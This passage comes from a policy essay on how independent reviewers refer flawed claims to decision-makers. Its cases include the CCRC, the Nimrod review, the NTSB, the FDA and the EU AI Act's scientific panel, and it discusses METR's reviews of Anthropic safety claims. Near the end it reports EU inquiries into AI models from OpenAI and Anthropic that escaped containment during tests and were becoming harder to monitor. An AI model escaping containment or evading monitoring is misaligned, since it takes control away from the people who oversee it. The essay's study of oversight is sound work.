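Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers acceleration Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed. The company said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It had planned to have much stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by this point. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in the filing only that it was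 evaluating the implications.

The timing alone does not show that METR's review produced this statement. According to ETV Bharat, when McCandlish defended the redactions on 5 November, he also said that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose anything that might matter to investors. Anthropic's estimates were also already rising. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the documentation for one of its models, about six weeks earlier, listed a speed-up of 1.5 or more.

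METR may still have had some influence. It had submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic before publication. Ajeya Cotra of METR had also said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, which would have made a denial awkward. Finding out would require comparing Anthropic's internal position before and after it read the report. The evidence of influence is much better for October 2025, because METR recorded its question, Anthropic's first answer and the revision that followed.

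### A safety case that an independent adviser approved

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before, and an independent adviser had approved the manufacturer's work on it.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. His 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The safety case, which Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish", had been the best chance to find that danger.

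BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared most of the safety case. When it handed the case over, about 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified, and these included the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230. Yet at a 2004 meeting BAE gave its customer, a Ministry of Defence team, the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

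QinetiQ's independence from BAE was no use because QinetiQ skipped the basic job of checking the evidence. It was also working for the team that wanted the safety case finished. METR's reviews of Anthropic are much better. They identify weak arguments one by one, and Anthropic has had to answer them.

Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. People who held this assumption treated the safety case as paperwork and did not test the assumption. METR's reliance on weeks of public use without a major incident is uncomfortably similar, but METR stated openly how much its confidence depended on this, so others can challenge it.

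Past safety is also weaker evidence when the system has changed. The RAF added air-to-air refuelling long after the Nimrod entered service, so the earliest years of safe flying gave little evidence about the danger that refuelling created. METR made a similar objection in March 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because it resembled Opus 4.5. METR thought the changes in scale and training were too large for the older model's behaviour to offer much reassurance.

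### Confirmation bias, and a reply

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that confirmation bias leads people who have to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, because they are more likely to find a hazard if finding one counts as success. She also pointed out that there was very little evidence that safety cases worked better than other methods.

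Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who work on safety cases, accept that the bias is real but think a safety case can counter it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they propose that a safety case's authors and reviewers look for "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. The authors must then answer each defeater or leave it in the document as a remaining doubt. In the pharmacy example, the hospital drugs missing from patients' records would be a defeater. Haddon-Cave's remedy had a similar aim. *The Nimrod Review* recommended keeping the documents but calling them "risk cases", so that their authors would think about danger.

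The reply is convincing about the written argument. Anthropic already does some of what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. A separate internal team has written critical reviews of its risk reports, and the August report lists ways its misalignment section could be wrong, for example because models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

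But bias can also affect the evidence before anyone writes the argument, and Leveson's criticism is harder to answer there. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees could lean towards a reassuring answer without anyone acting in bad faith, because its questions reflected an expectation of low ability and the follow-up went only to people whose answers implied more risk. A list of defeaters drawn up afterwards could expose these faults but not recover the answers a neutral survey would have produced.

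METR's October 2025 advice to Anthropic would help with this. METR asked the company to spell out which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what result would change the conclusion, and to make more predictions about its models' performance in advance. For the survey, Anthropic could have told METR, before anyone answered, how many of the 16 respondents would have to disagree for it to withdraw its claim.

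## How strong the evidence must be before a matter is referred

Reviewers who test a claim usually finish with some doubt about it, but seldom with proof that it is wrong. A referral-only body therefore needs a rule for how much doubt justifies a referral. If the threshold is too high, unsound convictions or safety claims will stand. If it is too low, the decision-maker will have to work through many weak referrals and may start to treat every referral as weak.

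### The real possibility test

The CCRC can refer a conviction only if it sees a "real possibility" that an appeal would succeed, but Parliament did not define that phrase. A court interpreted it in 1999, when an applicant named Pearson challenged the CCRC's refusal to refer a case. Lord Bingham, then Lord Chief Justice, said the prospect must be more than "an outside chance or a bare possibility" but could be less than a probability.

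If a case depends on new evidence, the CCRC has to predict whether the court would agree to consider the evidence and whether it would then overturn the conviction. According to Hoyle's *The Challenges for England’s Post-Conviction Review Body*, the judges consider whether the evidence is believable, whether it could support an appeal, and whether the defence had a good reason for not using it at the trial. A defendant can't normally hold back an expert witness at trial and produce them after losing.

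The court overturns a conviction it finds "unsafe", without having to find that the person is innocent. In 2001 the House of Lords, then the highest court, advised judges in difficult cases to ask whether the new evidence might reasonably have affected the jury's decision. A commissioner may therefore have to predict whether three judges will think that new evidence, such as a DNA result, might have changed the jury's verdict.

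### Predicting the court instead of judging the case

Critics of the predictive test say the CCRC should assess whether a conviction is safe rather than what the court is likely to do, according to the Law Commission's *Criminal Appeals* (2025). The Law Commission is an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. The charity APPEAL (2022), which represents people who say they were wrongly convicted, argues that the test makes the CCRC a gatekeeper for the court.

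If the court is too reluctant to overturn convictions, the CCRC has to be just as reluctant to refer them. In Hoyle's example, judges became less willing to quash a conviction because of police misconduct alone, and the CCRC then told staff in its internal guidance that misconduct was not decisive in itself. In most of the cases she studied where staff found misconduct, they did not think it met the threshold. The court therefore had fewer chances to reconsider its approach.

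The effect can be large. Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim is 60% likely to be unsound, and the decision-maker acts on only 30% of the unsound claims it receives and none of the sound ones. A referral then has an 18% chance of success (30% of 60%). If the reviewer may refer only matters with at least a 25% chance of success, it cannot refer this claim. If the 25% threshold applied instead to the chance that the claim is unsound, the reviewer could easily refer it.

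With this decision-maker, the reviewer would have to be at least 83% sure that a claim was unsound before referring it. If the decision-maker acted on only 20% of unsound claims, the reviewer could never refer anything, even if it were certain that a claim was unsound. Under a predictive threshold, the decision-makers who most need correction therefore receive the fewest referrals.

The usual reply is that a referral the court will reject helps nobody. The legal scholar Kevin Kerrigan, in *Real Possibility or Fat Chance?*, points out that the court would still apply its own test whatever test the CCRC used. Referrals bound to fail would give applicants false hope and take time from stronger cases. Graham Zellick, then the CCRC's chair, told MPs in 2006 that if the CCRC had to find only an arguable case, it would not need commissioners.

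Weak referrals can also damage the reviewer's standing. The court has publicly rebuked the CCRC for some referrals, and Alastair MacGregor, a former deputy chair, wrote that it was simply realistic to acknowledge the downsides of over-ambitious referrals. The Law Commission found this attitude worrying, according to The Justice Gap's *‘Not just improper but unconstitutional’*. Parliament had given the CCRC discretion over what to refer, and the Law Commission thought the judges' attempts to restrict that discretion were arguably unconstitutional.

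Kerrigan is right that a new threshold would not change how the court decides. In the example above, the decision-maker would still reject 82 of every 100 such referrals, but it would act on the other 18, and an 18% chance is probably worth a hearing for someone serving a life sentence. The danger to the CCRC's standing may also be smaller than MacGregor feared. Hoyle and Sato found only a few borderline cases in which they thought the CCRC could have done more to change the court's approach, and they judged that referring those cases would have posed little risk to its relationship with the court. They also thought that even a failed appeal could expose faults in the justice system.

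### Andrew Malkinson's three applications

In July 2003 a man strangled and raped a woman in Salford, near Manchester. The prosecution of Andrew Malkinson relied heavily on identifications by the victim and two other witnesses. A jury convicted him in February 2004, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in 2006. In 2007, a test of the victim's top found DNA in a place connected with the attack. It did not come from Malkinson or the victim's boyfriend.

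Malkinson applied to the CCRC in 2009. It rejected that application in 2012 and a second one in 2020. He left prison in December 2020, after 17 years. APPEAL obtained further DNA evidence for him, and the CCRC referred the case on his third application. The court quashed his convictions in July 2023. It also relied on two failures to disclose evidence. The defence had not received a photograph that undermined the victim's identification, and did not know that both other witnesses had convictions for dishonesty.

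The CCRC commissioned the barrister Chris Henley to review its conduct. Law Gazette reported that he found a "complete failure to get to grips with" the possible significance of the DNA in the first application. According to The Independent's *Andrew Malkinson*, Henley also found that the CCRC had considered rejecting the third application. The CCRC accepted his nine recommendations, and its chair apologised to Malkinson.

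The case is weaker evidence against the real possibility test than it first appears. Henley thought the CCRC had missed an opportunity in 2009 to have the case referred, so the existing test did not stand in the way. The main failure was that CCRC staff did not understand what the DNA meant. The test may still have contributed, because people who have to predict a court's decision will naturally study its last one. Henley found that the CCRC had concentrated too much on the court's reasons for dismissing the 2006 appeal, although the judges in that appeal had no DNA evidence before them.

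The CCRC had also been warned about missed DNA evidence. About a decade before Malkinson's exoneration, the court overturned Victor Nealon's conviction for attempted rape. An internal CCRC report then recommended reviewing similar cases in which a chance to use DNA had been missed, but the CCRC did not act on it, according to Solicitors Journal's *The long road to reform after Andrew Malkinson's exoneration*. The CCRC has since announced that it will re-examine almost 5,500 rejected cases for new DNA opportunities, as The Justice Gap's *‘The CCRC’s re-examination of thousands of cases isn’t enough to restore confidence’* reported. The results should give a better estimate of how many referrals it has missed, but only among cases that DNA can settle.

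### What the commission's results show

By March 2024 the CCRC had completed 31,479 cases and referred 855 of them (2.7%). Appeal courts had heard 833 of the referrals and allowed 590 of those appeals (71%). Hoyle and Sato found that the CCRC usually referred between 1% and 4% of applications, though Hoyle reports lower rates of 0.8% in 2016–17 and 0.9% in 2018–19. According to the CCRC, it made 45 referrals in 2025–26, which was about 2.4% of that year's applications and 80% more referrals than two years earlier.

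Groups of related cases can change the success rate considerably. By May 2020, 450 of 670 appeals had succeeded, or 67%. Of the 163 appeals heard between then and March 2024, 140 succeeded, or 86%. The Post Office scandal probably explains much of the rise. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches, using evidence from faulty accounting software. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the first 42 appellants, and the CCRC had referred many of their cases. In October 2026 the court quashed the convictions of five financial traders in another group of referrals and praised the CCRC's work.

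The wording of a test may matter less than the people who apply it. Someone appealing for the first time needs permission from a judge, who has to find only that the appeal is "arguable". Judges grant permission in only about a tenth of conviction cases, even though "arguable" sounds easier to show than a real possibility of success. About two-thirds of the conviction appeals that the court then hears succeed, which is close to the rate for CCRC referrals. Kerrigan also notes that referrals tripled after the CCRC took over the power to refer from the Home Office, even though the CCRC had a stricter rule and the Home Office had no statutory threshold.

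Even within the CCRC, commissioners applied the same rules very differently. Between 2010 and 2013, two commissioners each screened 28 applications from people who had not yet appealed, which the CCRC can take only in exceptional circumstances. One commissioner found possible exceptional circumstances in one case and the other found them in 14. Hoyle found no significant difference between the two sets of applicants in sex, type of offence, custody status or time of application.

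Inspectors examined the CCRC's casework for the first time in 2026. According to the CCRC, they agreed with its conclusions in all 60 sampled cases but found its quality checks inconsistent. The sample is small, though. Even if inspectors chose the cases at random, the true rate of wrong conclusions could still be as high as about 5%, or around 90 cases a year at the present number of applications.

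### How success can come from caution

A review body's uptake rate is the share of its referrals on which the decision-maker acts. The rate is easy to calculate, and a high one makes the body look competent. But a body can also raise its rate by referring only the cases that the decision-maker is most likely to act on.

Suppose a body receives 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsound. It refers 80% of the unsound claims and 5% of the sound ones, which makes 40 correct referrals and about 48 mistaken ones. Fewer than half of the referrals are correct, even though the reviewers are good at their job, because there are 19 sound claims for every unsound one. If the decision-maker acts on 60% of the correct referrals and none of the mistaken ones, it corrects 24 of the 50 unsound claims.

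The table compares this body with a more cautious one, which refers 40% of the unsound claims and 0.5% of the sound ones.

| Of 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsound | Bolder body | More cautious body |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound claims referred | 40 | 20 |
| Sound claims referred | About 48 | About 5 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 45% | 80% |
| Uptake rate | 27% | 48% |
| Faults corrected | 24 | 12 |

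The cautious body has by far the better uptake rate but corrects half as many faults. The bolder body corrects 12 more, but the decision-maker has to examine 63 more referrals, or about five for each extra fault corrected. That extra work seems worthwhile if the fault is a wrongful life sentence, but not if it is a misprint. In practice nobody knows how many of the 1,000 claims are unsound, so outsiders can calculate the uptake rate but not the number of faults that the body missed.

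Kerrigan thought a success rate of about 70% was surprisingly high for a test that requires less than a probability, and that the rate could be much lower without breaching the Act. A parliamentary committee drew a similar conclusion in 1999, when ten of the first 13 referrals had succeeded. They may well be right, but the average success rate isn't enough to prove it, because a body that refers every case with at least a 25% chance of success will also refer some that are almost certain to succeed, and its average could be 70%.

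The results of the weakest referrals would be more informative. Commissioners could record their estimate of each case's chance of success when they refer it. If the cases rated at 30% succeeded 60% of the time, the CCRC would know it was underestimating the court's willingness to overturn convictions.

### The Law Commission's review

In February 2025 the Law Commission provisionally proposed replacing the real possibility test with one based on the CCRC's own view of the case. Of the 35 respondents to its earlier question about the test, 34 thought the test hindered the correction of miscarriages of justice. Only the Crown Prosecution Service defended it. The alternatives under discussion include testing whether a miscarriage of justice may have occurred, whether the conviction is or may be unsafe, and whether there are arguable grounds of appeal.

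Penney Lewis, the law commissioner in charge, said there was persuasive evidence that the test could make the CCRC investigate too narrowly and neglect evidence that might clear someone. That risk is a better argument for changing the test than the number of referrals. An investigator who expects the court to dismiss an argument has little reason to look for evidence supporting it, so predicting the court's response can distort the case before anyone applies the threshold.

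The Justice Gap reported that Zellick, in the New Law Journal, called the proposal a distraction. He thought the larger problem was the Court of Appeal, which he described as uneven and short of experience in criminal law. Kerrigan had also concluded that the court was the main obstacle. The Law Commission has partly accepted this, since it also proposes that the court should normally order a retrial whenever it admits new evidence that could have led the jury to acquit. In the arithmetic above, that would raise the share of correct referrals on which the decision-maker acts above 60%, so even a predictive test would let more cases through.

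Opinions differ on how much a new test would change. The legal academic Hannah Quirk supports one but estimates that it would make no difference in 95% of cases. The CCRC warned that 25,000 former applicants could reasonably ask it to reconsider their cases. Lewis expected some people to reapply but said, in remarks to a lawyers' conference published by The Justice Gap, that she did not foresee a flood of hopeless referrals. If Quirk's estimate held for all 25,000 applicants, the new test would make a difference in 1,250 cases.

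A new test based on the CCRC's view would not necessarily help people who were convicted on weak evidence. The CCRC normally needs evidence or arguments that no court has heard, and researchers at Exeter University found that this makes the weakest convictions the hardest to refer. The Justice Gap's *Miscarriages of justice watchdog struggling to refer weakest convictions back to courts* describes one case they studied, in which a witness failed to pick out the defendant at a first identity parade but did so at a second, months later. The witness had also first described an attacker of a different race from the defendant. The jury knew how weak the evidence was and convicted anyway, so there was little left to discover.

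The Law Commission's *Criminal appeals* project page gives 2026 as the planned date for a final report. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December, so the real possibility test remains in force.

### Thresholds in other countries

Kerrigan divides a referral threshold into how sure the reviewers must be and what they must be sure of. Other review commissions have changed one or both.

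| Commission | Referral threshold | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| England, Wales and Northern Ireland | A real possibility that the court would not uphold the conviction | Refer the case to an appeal court |
| Scotland | A miscarriage of justice may have occurred, and a referral is in the interests of justice | Refer the case to the High Court |
| New Zealand | A referral is in the interests of justice; the chance of success is one factor | Refer the case to an appeal court |
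| Norway | Usually, new evidence that seems likely to lead to an acquittal or a much lighter sentence | Order the case reopened, for another court to try again |
| Canada | Reasonable grounds to believe that a miscarriage of justice may have occurred, and action is in the interests of justice | Order a new trial or hearing, or refer the case to a court of appeal |
| North Carolina | Enough evidence of factual innocence to merit a judge's review | Refer the case to a panel of three judges |

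The Norwegian and Canadian commissions can order a retrial themselves, whereas in England the Court of Appeal makes that decision. Canada's 2024 law also lets its new commission make an ordinary referral instead. Neither commission can acquit anyone, but both can send a case to a new court without persuading appeal judges that the first verdict was unsafe.

Scotland's test does not mention what the court will do, which has made it popular with English reformers. Kerrigan was sceptical, because Scottish appeal judges also decide whether there has been a miscarriage of justice, so a commissioner who applies the test properly must still consider how the judges understand that phrase. When he wrote, the Scottish commission was referring around 10% of applications, far more than the English one. He attributed this to the kinds of case it received and its good relationship with the court. The commission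 had once referred a murder conviction because it felt uneasy about it, while admitting that the court had never recognised unease as a ground.

New Zealand's compromise looks sensible. Its commission must consider a case's chance of success but may refer one with a poor chance if there are other good reasons, such as an important legal question. North Carolina's commission considers only claims that the person had nothing to do with the crime, so an unfair trial alone is not grounds for referral. At least five of its eight members must agree to a referral, and all eight must agree if the person pleaded guilty.

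### A threshold for AI claims

A threshold that let reviewers refer only false AI safety claims would have excluded METR's main finding in May 2026, that Anthropic's conclusion was probably right but its evidence was inadequate. The English courts' concept of an unsafe conviction is a better model. It lets judges quash a conviction without deciding that the person is innocent. Reviewers should likewise be able to refer an unsupported safety claim without first showing that the model is dangerous.

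The AI Act sets a low threshold for the EU's scientific panel. The panel may issue a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model is capable enough to fall under the stricter rules for systemic risk. Its members do not have to predict how the AI Office will respond, whereas critics of the British test object mainly to its requirement for such a prediction.

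But an alert also needs a majority, or 31 of the 60 votes on a full panel, whereas three commissioners are enough for a CCRC referral. In practice, the evidence must be strong enough to persuade 31 members. Suppose 12 specialists in computer security see good reason to suspect that a model can break into power stations. If at least 30 of the other 48 members abstain because they feel unqualified to judge, there can be no alert.

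Majority voting also magnifies small differences in members' willingness to act. If each of the 60 members had an independent 60% chance of voting for an alert, it would pass about 93% of the time. If each had a 40% chance, it would pass about 4% of the time. Real votes would not be independent, since only a few members would have seen the developer's documents, and the outcome might depend on how convincing those few were. A rule that allowed, say, 15 members to send the AI Office a warning marked as a minority view would prevent majority voting from turning a low legal threshold into a high one in practice.

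Reviewers who work by invitation have no statutory threshold, but if they are anxious not to put companies off, as METR admits it was at OpenAI, they may still begin to leave out findings that the developer seems certain to dismiss. As a safeguard, reviewers could apply the threshold only to their own view of the claim and record any forecast of the developer's response separately.

The right threshold also depends on the stakes, so no fixed percentage suits every case. Suppose that examining a referral costs the decision-maker €100,000, that an uncorrected fault would cost the public €10 million, and that the decision-maker acts on 30% of the unsound claims it receives. A referral is then worth making if the claim is more than about 3% likely to be unsound, because 3.3% of 30% of €10 million is roughly €100,000. If each referral that the decision-maker does not act on also damages the reviewers'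 standing by the equivalent of €500,000, the threshold rises to about 19%. MacGregor's worry about standing therefore matters a great deal for ordinary faults, but much less for a fault that could cost €1 billion, where the threshold is about 0.2% even with that damage included.

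## What the decision-maker must do with a referral

Even a strong referral achieves little if the decision-maker doesn't have to read it. Some decision-makers must hold a hearing or answer in writing, while others may ignore referrals.

### From a compulsory hearing to free choice

The Court of Appeal has the heaviest duty. It must hear every conviction the CCRC refers and explain its decision in a judgment. The referral also influences which arguments the judges hear, because the appellant needs their permission to argue grounds unrelated to the CCRC's reasons.

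The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't make recipients consider its recommendations, but federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to answer each one in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for anything it accepts and reasons for anything it refuses. The public can read both the recommendation and the reply.

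A Secretary who refuses therefore has to do so openly, but nobody rules on whether the reasons are good enough. The deadline also doesn't cover the manufacturers, trade associations, unions and state governments that receive many of the board's recommendations. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), its staff analysed 121 responses in the year to September 2025 and followed up 138 times by phone or email with recipients who had not replied.

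British ministers have no such deadline when they reject an ombudsman's findings, but a court may examine their reasons. The Parliamentary Ombudsman investigates complaints about government departments and can recommend a remedy but not impose one. In 2006 the ombudsman, Ann Abraham, found that official information had misled workers about how safe their company pensions would be if their employer went bust. The government rejected the finding, and Henry Bradley and three other people who had lost pensions went to court.

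In the 2008 Bradley case, the Court of Appeal held that a minister may reject an ombudsman's finding only for cogent reasons. The minister needed a reason to prefer a different view of the facts to the conclusion of someone who had investigated the complaint, and it was not enough that a reasonable minister could have held that view. The court decided that the minister had no adequate reason to reject the finding on misleading information.

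This test covers the quality of the reasons, which the American law does not, but it works only if someone can afford to sue. It also protects findings better than recommendations. In December 2024 ministers accepted the ombudsman's finding that a department had been too slow to write to women about a rise in their pension age. They apologised, but refused to pay the compensation the ombudsman recommended.

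The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most freedom of these decision-makers. Its committees of outside experts vote on new drugs, but the agency does not have to follow their votes. In November 2020 the FDA asked one committee whether the more favourable of two trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

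In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, through a procedure that requires only a reasonable likelihood of benefit. It had not asked the committee to vote on that procedure. Three committee members resigned in protest, but they could not make the agency consult them on it. A decision-maker who chooses what to ask its advisers can sometimes avoid an unwelcome answer by basing its decision on a question it did not ask them.

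### An EU alert, step by step

The EU's qualified alert falls somewhere in the middle of this range. The AI Office must decide on each alert by a deadline, but it is largely free to choose the outcome. The European Commission's *Article 90* lists what an alert must contain, and the 2025 regulation on the scientific panel sets out the procedure.

1. A simple majority of the panel's members votes to issue the alert.
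2. The panel puts its reasons in writing. It describes the relevant facts, gives a contact at the developer and may add information that it gathered on its own initiative.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel. It can correct or withdraw the alert later.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the answer arrives.
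5. If the AI Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Two or three of its options are mild, such as asking the developer for documents, but the Commission can also order a model off the market. The panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two other members to advise on the measures.
6. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

Two weeks is much shorter than the 90 days that the US Secretary of Transportation has. But in that time the AI Office only has to decide whether to begin any action, and a single request for documents would be enough. The regulation also doesn't limit how often the office may ask the panel for more information, so an unwilling office could delay the decision for a long time.

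An office willing to act on a referral could do a lot. The European Commission's *Article 92* lists a qualified alert as a particular reason to evaluate a model for systemic risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can also lead the Commission to place a model under the stricter rules for systemic risk.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, the evaluators may get access to a model's weights and source code, and even the same access as the developer's employees. The European Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate selection. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. An alert can therefore lead to much stronger action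 than an NTSB recommendation, but only if the AI Office chooses to act.

### Closing an alert without explanation

The rules do not require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert. The omission is odd, because the European Commission requires reasons when the office refuses to obtain documents for the panel or rejects a national authority's request for the panel's help.

The July regulation does not fill the gap. It requires a formal decision to close proceedings that could have led to a fine. If those proceedings began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the developer's model, the company may comment before the Commission closes them, but the panel has no such right when the AI Office closes its alert. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, but it is unclear whether a panel that the Commission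 set up could rely on it.

The public might not see the alert either. The panel's secretariat must publish the "opinions or recommendations" that the panel produces while carrying out its tasks under Article 68 of the Act, except for confidential material. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* includes alerting the AI Office among those tasks, so a lawyer could argue that an alert counts as an opinion. But the regulation covers alerts in a separate chapter, which does not mention publication.

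The AI Office does not have to publish its response. It must tell the AI Board about the measures it takes, but it has no duty to report the alerts it closes. The panel could therefore warn that a model was dangerous, and the AI Office could close the alert two weeks later without the member states or the public learning of the warning or the closure. The Commission could solve much of this problem by extending the duty to give reasons, which already applies to document requests, to cover alerts.

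The panel appears not to have issued any alerts by early December 2026, though an alert might not be public. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, updated on 5 November, mentions none, and neither does the Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The procedure has also had little time to work. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would rely on qualified alerts to monitor models until its own enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so there was nobody to issue an alert for ten of the twelve months before those powers began.

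### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel has influenced the AI Office's first inquiry without issuing an alert. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the panel that the first requests had gone out.

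The European Commission reports that the panel has since contributed questions to the requests sent to both companies, presumably in later requests than the ones Virkkunen described. The AI Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

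Asking about every breach is much broader than METR and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI, which covered a single attack and dates that OpenAI chose. It could also reveal incidents unknown outside the companies.

Unlike an alert, contributing questions lets the experts help before the AI Office has made up its mind, and it doesn't require 31 votes. But the office has no deadline for dealing with their suggestions and no duty to explain which ones it left out. The Commission's account does not identify the panel's questions, so outsiders can't tell how many the office used or whether they changed anything.

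The Commission's next decision is whether to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to do so that month or in January. A spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The decision is difficult partly because the AI Act exempts some research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers models that escape during tests. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

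In an open letter described by Uuk, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. If the Commission acts, it will be hard to tell how much the panel contributed, because the AI Office was already pursuing both companies.

### What uptake rates measure

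People often judge an advisory body by how often decision-makers follow its advice. C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues (2023) measured this for the FDA's drug committees in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, comparing the committees' votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the agency did afterwards.

Two ombudsmen publish their own rates. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman handles complaints about English councils, and the European Ombudsman handles complaints about EU institutions, mostly the Commission.

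| Body | Result | What counts as success | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | 79 recommendations closed as acceptable in the year to September 2025; 1,143 still open | The recipient took action that satisfied the board | The NTSB |
| FDA drug committees | The agency's action matched 88% of votes | The agency did what the majority had voted for | Outside researchers |
| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman | Above 99% in recent years | The council carried out the remedy | The ombudsman |
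| European Ombudsman | Around 80% in most years | The institution responded satisfactorily to a proposal | The ombudsman |

The ombudsman for English councils mostly asks for things like an apology, a modest payment or a review of procedures, and the council has often agreed to the remedy before the case ends. Refusing can also be embarrassing. If a council persistently refuses to act on a formal report, the ombudsman can make it publish a statement in a local newspaper describing what it has failed to do. For these reasons, councils' compliance doesn't show that they listen to their ombudsman better than the FDA listens to its scientists.

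The NTSB asks for new regulations and redesigned vehicles, which can take many years. In one year it issued 138 recommendations and closed 79 as acceptable, but the ratio is not an uptake rate, because many of the 79 were issued in earlier years. At 79 a year, it would take more than 14 years to close all the recommendations now open as acceptable, and recipients will probably refuse some of them.

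The uptake rate can change considerably depending on whether it includes open recommendations. If recipients have adopted 60 of a body's 100 recommendations, refused 15 and not yet decided on 25, the rate is 80% of the decided recommendations but only 60% of the total. A decision-maker who adopted the easy recommendations and left the difficult ones open would score 100% on the first measure.

A high rate may also reflect agreement more than influence, because the FDA employs its own scientists, who would often have reached the same conclusion as the committee. The agency also followed committees much less often when they opposed a drug than when they supported one. Daval and colleagues found that it approved 97% of new drugs that a committee had supported, but went on to approve about a third of those that a committee had opposed. Some of the approvals that went against a committee may have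 been justified, since a company can submit new evidence after losing a vote.

The CCRC's success rate of about 71% also differs, because the real possibility test screens out the weakest cases. None of these figures is a target for AI reviewers. A record of what a developer changed after each question, like the one METR kept in October 2025, is a better measure of a reviewer's influence.

### Fifty recommendations after a collision

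On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines flight collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Within six weeks the NTSB made its first recommendations, urging the FAA to keep helicopters off part of a route near the airport when planes were using certain runways. The FAA closed that part of the route within days.

The board's full investigation took a year and produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). One of the most important recommendations concerned ADS-B In, which picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn a crew about nearby traffic. Aircraft in most of the controlled airspace over the United States must already broadcast their positions, but the FAA does not require ADS-B In.

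The NTSB simulated the accident with a working ADS-B In system on the airliner. The crew would have received one alert 59 seconds before the collision and another at 35 seconds. The board recommended that the FAA require the equipment, with audible alerts, on all aircraft that have to broadcast their positions in the same airspace. It made a similar recommendation to the Pentagon about military aircraft.

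In February 2026 members of the House of Representatives were considering a bill, the ALERT Act. The board told them that the bill, as introduced, would address "a few" of the board's recommendations and that many key provisions fell short. The board could not support a bill that left out the requirement for ADS-B In.

This was partial uptake, but counting recommendations would be a poor way to measure it. Only one or two of the 50 recommendations concern ADS-B In, so a law could adopt 96% of them and still omit equipment that could have given the airliner's crew almost a minute's warning.

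The board could not make Congress change the bill, but it published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its own recommendations, so legislators and the victims' families could see which recommendations the bill left out. AI reviewers could easily publish a similar comparison when a developer announces safeguards after an incident. It would be most useful if the reviewers had already published their recommendations, because the developer could not then choose which problems its safeguards should be measured against.

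However, the board was judging compliance with its own advice, and it does not have to weigh the cost of what it recommends. Congress and the FAA do, and this requirement would affect a great many small aircraft, so a legislator could believe everything in the board's report and still want a weaker rule.

### How disagreement makes advice vaguer

When an adviser and a decision-maker want different things, the decision-maker has reason to distrust the advice. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that some information can be lost even if both sides are rational and know exactly how far apart their aims are.

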